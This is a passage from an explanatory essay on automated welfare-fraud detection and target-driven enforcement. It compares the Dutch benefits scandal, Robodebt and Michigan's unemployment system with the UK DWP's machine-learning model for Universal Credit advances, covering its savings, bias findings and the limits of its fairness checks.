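The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks on benefits and had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. Managers ran the benefits department on this basis until 2019. Such a target could reward severe decisions as well as those based on weak evidence, since cutting an allowance to zero presumably saves more than reducing it. Stopping the allowances of a whole group could also help meet the target, much as banning innocent users raised the platform's compliance rate in the earlier example.

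But the target can't have created the all-or-nothing approach, which was several years older. At most, it gave managers a reason to keep it. In 2013, politicians also demanded a crackdown after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (NL Times, 2024) reports that a later parliamentary inquiry also blamed stricter fraud laws, under which agencies took tougher action against innocent mistakes. A comparison with similar agencies that had no target would help separate these causes.

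New York's tax collection system is a counterexample because it pursued revenue without becoming harsher. It worked on unpaid taxes that the department had already recorded, while Robodebt's main weakness was at an earlier step, deciding whether a debt existed. A revenue objective may be much less dangerous when the agency can't raise its score by inventing debts.

Michigan's documented aims were to make fraud findings faster and better and to change the agency's culture. A contractor recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they "viewed as too punitive on the claimant". Their reluctance had informally protected people from a harsh law, but no performance measure included it, and the contractor saw it as a fault to correct. An agency that automates to overcome its staff's hesitation should first find out why they hesitate.

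### Newer tools in Britain

These three affairs are a biased sample, because governments set up royal commissions only for systems that fail. Britain has a newer tool with a much better record so far, although the published evidence is incomplete.

People claiming Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The government made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A machine-learning model scores the requests before the department pays. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that caseworkers review every request the model flags and that the model can't refuse one by itself.

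This order of events removes much of the danger. In Michigan, a wrong flag could lead straight to a penalty and a seized tax refund, while in Britain it leads to questions and a delay. The delay can still be serious for someone who needs the advance to buy food, but it doesn't leave them with a wrongful debt.

The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that it is three times as effective as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong. If manual sampling found fraud in 5 percent of the claims it picked, a model three times as effective would find it in 15 percent, and the other 85 percent of the people it flagged would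 be innocent.

The department has published more about which groups the model flags. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. An assessment published in July 2025 found that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals.

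In August 2026, the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, said the department had shown it evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is better than the Dutch model, which used citizenship directly. But leaving nationality out doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other facts about a person can be closely related to it. The watchdog couldn't publish the details, so outsiders have to rely on its assurance.

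The department also compares how often caseworkers reject the requests that the model refers from each group, as Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* explains. This check is sensible but has two limits. First, suppose the model flags 4 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, and caseworkers reject a quarter of the flagged requests in both. The flags are equally accurate, but innocent people in the first group are still about twice as likely to face a delay. Second, caseworkers may be more suspicious of a request because the model flagged it. Giving them some unflagged requests as well, without revealing which are which, would show how much the flags influence their decisions.

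The model's savings are tiny compared with those from Targeted Case Review, the department's programme for reviewing existing Universal Credit claims. That programme saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11 percent more than expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In 2024–25 it found mistakes in 20 percent of the claims it reviewed. Those figures count incorrect claims but don't show how many of the claimants were dishonest or how the department treated them.

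The pressure to save money is growing. The department says it expects its spending on advanced analytics to save well over £1 billion by 2030–31, far more than the advances model has saved so far. It had four more models in development and testing in October 2025, and has piloted some for problems such as undeclared partners, savings and self-employment. If it uses these models on claims it is already paying, a mistaken finding could lead to a demand to repay months of benefits. The department would then have to give caseworkers enough time to establish what each person actually earned or owned.
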